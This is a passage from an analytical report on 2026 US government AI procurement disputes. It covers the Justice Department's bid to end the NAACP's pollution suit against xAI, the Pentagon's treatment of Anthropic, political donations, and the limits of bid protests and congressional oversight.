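On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) includes a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley wrote that Grok was one of just three models suitable for mission-critical work on Secret and Top Secret networks. He also credited Grok, used through Maven, with enabling US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours in Iran. Other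 reports say the military was using Claude in Maven during the same war, so Grok may have been only partly responsible.

According to the declaration, Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*). At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 tokens per second from each GPU, that would keep roughly 23 GPUs busy around the clock. Even at a tenth of that speed, and with peaks of twice the average, Maven would need fewer than 500. Colossus II has more than 550,000, and SpaceX has never said that any of them may handle secret data. Turning off the turbines would therefore be very unlikely to stop Maven.

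Stanley also argued that xAI would lose capacity to train future versions of Grok, which would make it harder for the Pentagon to keep pace with adversaries. This is a better argument, because the Pentagon's experience with Claude gave it good reason to want several competing suppliers. But SpaceX was renting out more than half of the GPUs at its two Colossus sites, many of them to Anthropic, a company the Pentagon had banned. If training Grok were urgent, SpaceX could take back the chips it rents to Anthropic on 90 days' notice, probably including some in Colossus II, the site better suited to training.

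The Justice Department did not ask the court to weigh any of this, and told the judge that its reasons did not determine whether the case should end. It argued that the Clean Air Act lets the federal government join a citizen's lawsuit at any time, that this right includes the right to dismiss it, and that the Constitution puts the executive branch in charge of enforcing federal law. Under that theory, the government could protect any polluter from citizen lawsuits, whether or not the polluter had military customers. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, a law firm's analysis, compares the claimed power to one that Congress expressly gave the department over private fraud lawsuits brought on the government's behalf.

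The NAACP said in *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's xAI* (2026) that the Justice Department wanted xAI to be free to break the law "solely because the Trump administration says so". It also argued that the act lets the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), not the Justice Department, join a case. The department says the EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, supports its motion, according to E&E News' *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also opposes the lawsuit and warned that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

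In September the government appealed before Judge Debra Brown had issued a written ruling, and the appeals court refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). On 19 October Brown let the government join the lawsuit but not dismiss it. She wrote that Congress allowed regulators to block a citizen's lawsuit only by starting their own case and pursuing it diligently, which the EPA had not done. Brown called the national security argument irrelevant to the motion, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

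Four days later the department filed a new claim asking Brown to declare that the lawsuit can't proceed over the government's objection. On 30 October she rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind her.

The government could do better on appeal. In a 2024 pollution case against ExxonMobil, eight judges of the appeals court that covers Mississippi signed an opinion warning that citizens' lawsuits could usurp the executive's role, although seven others disagreed.

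The Justice Department's help may have delayed a decision on whether xAI has to switch the turbines off. Brown had scheduled a hearing for 24 August on the NAACP's request to stop them while the case continues, but two months later she had not ruled on it. Delay alone could help xAI a great deal, because an order against the temporary turbines will do it little harm once the permanent ones are running. A competitor that waited for permits would have had no computing power to sell in the meantime.

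### Opposite decisions about Anthropic

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk, but the White House soon made an exception for the NSA. By May 2026 Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had authorised the agency to keep using Mythos, one of Anthropic's advanced models, because it could run on older chips than the newest versions of ChatGPT needed.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that White House officials also saw no need for intelligence agencies to insist on "any lawful use", the clause the Pentagon and Anthropic had clashed over. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesperson, would not discuss the chip shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims".

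One agency with a pressing need and few alternatives kept Anthropic after the president had told the whole government to drop it. This exception is useful evidence of what agencies would have chosen on merit alone. On that basis, the Pentagon would probably have kept Anthropic's Claude for some work too. It had good reason to add OpenAI and Google, but could have done so without removing Claude.

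On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Also in June, the White House set limits that caused parts of the NSA to lose access to Mythos 5, so even the agency with the exception could not count on keeping the model.

There was a technical case for caution. Mythos is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic had at first shared it with only a few agencies, banks and other firms. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 that summer, but it did so at the government's request, whereas Anthropic received an order.

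*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published in the legal outlet Lawfare, argues that the government now licenses advanced models in practice, although the president's June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Unless the government publishes its criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it blocked a model because of the danger or because of who made it.

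### Donations and the choice of suppliers

Elon Musk gave more than $250 million to groups supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election, according to federal election filings. He then led DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting effort, until the end of May 2025. Days later he and Trump fell out in public, and Trump suggested cancelling government contracts with Musk's companies. The Pentagon still gave xAI a development agreement that July, alongside the other three developers.

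Some people suspected favouritism in the Pentagon's award to xAI, Elon Musk's company. Its chatbot, Grok, had posted antisemitic messages on X about a week earlier. A former employee of the Pentagon's AI office told NBC News that xAI had not been part of the office's plans when he left in March. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about the award and Musk's possible advantages. The Pentagon said that several developers' models had produced questionable output and that the risks did not justify excluding xAI.

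xAI belonged on the list on technical merit, because Grok 4, released that month, was among the best models on public tests. Its late addition looks less questionable because it does not seem to have pushed out a stronger company. The Pentagon signed with four developers and left out no obvious candidate.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports Trump, according to election filings. In February 2026 OpenAI signed its classified deal on the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation.

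That timing is weak evidence that the donation mattered, though it invites suspicion. In May the Pentagon also signed with Reflection, a small developer without a finished frontier model, and with Amazon, which Trump had attacked in 2019. The Pentagon seems to have wanted every capable supplier that would accept its terms. If so, a donation could have made little difference. Favouritism would matter more in a large compute lease, such as the one SpaceX has reportedly discussed with the Pentagon, because one company gets all the money.

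### Who gains from the budget

The White House's $9 billion request for the spy agencies would mainly help Nvidia and Amazon, without naming them, because they supply most of the agencies' chips and classified cloud services. OpenAI, which had urged Congress to fund more government computing, would also gain. Given who would benefit, the request was presumably not meant to reward Musk.

The failure to fund AI Arsenal has helped the companies that rent out chips, because the Pentagon has to rent the computing power it can't build. Congress may be pushing the Pentagon towards the more expensive option, but not necessarily as a favour to those companies. Senators put missile defence, drones and munitions first, and these have strong supporters of their own.

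### Bid protests and their limits

A company that loses an ordinary contract can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide and used all of them for Oracle's JEDI protest. A prompt protest normally stops work on the contract until GAO decides. The company can also go to the Court of Federal Claims, as Oracle and Amazon did. GAO and the court can catch a broken rule or a scoring mistake, but bias is much harder to prove because the law presumes that officials act in good faith.

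These protections are weaker for other transaction agreements. GAO reviews only whether the law allowed officials to use such an agreement, not how they chose the winner. Protests on that ground sometimes succeed. In 2018 the Pentagon announced a production agreement worth up to $950 million with a small company, REAN Cloud, then cut it to $65 million after complaints. Oracle still protested, and GAO ruled for it because the original notice had not mentioned production and REAN Cloud had not finished the prototype. Congress has since changed the law so that the notice does not have to mention production.

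Courts have been inconsistent about which award disputes they can hear. In 2019 SpaceX challenged the Air Force's agreements with three rival rocket companies, but the Court of Federal Claims ruled that it could not hear the case because the agreements were not part of a procurement. Its judges have since agreed to hear some disputes over prototypes that could lead to production. A developer that suspected favouritism in the 2025 AI awards would have had to spend months arguing about which court, if any, could hear the case.

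### Investigators, judges and the next Congress

Inspectors general can examine any kind of Pentagon contract, but they can't make the White House answer questions or make officials follow their recommendations. When the JEDI report came out, the responsible officials had not responded to its recommendations. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, as Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others.

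Journalists and watchdog groups can check officials' financial disclosures for conflicts of interest, but only if they know which officials to look up. The Pentagon's AI office has made its officials harder to identify. Vincent reports that its website now lists only two positions, while earlier versions included others. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI start-up, told Vincent that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

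Judges have been the most effective check so far. Brown refused to let the government end the Mississippi lawsuit, and the district court in California overturned some of the measures against Anthropic. But judges can act only when someone has broken the law, so they can do little if officials follow the rules and choose a president's ally over an equally capable competitor.

Congress can investigate even if no law was broken. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so from January 2027 they will chair the committees and can issue subpoenas. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. The committees could ask for the unredacted AI agreements, any messages between SpaceX and the administration about Southaven, and the Commerce Department's reasons for its June order. Trump could claim privilege again and veto new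 laws, but he needs Congress to pass a defence budget, and lawmakers can attach conditions to it.

One such condition could let GAO review how officials choose the winners of large other transaction agreements. Congress would have to define "large" carefully. A $100 million threshold would have covered all four AI agreements of 2025 if it applied to contract ceilings, but none of them if it applied to money committed, because each agreement started at just under $2 million.
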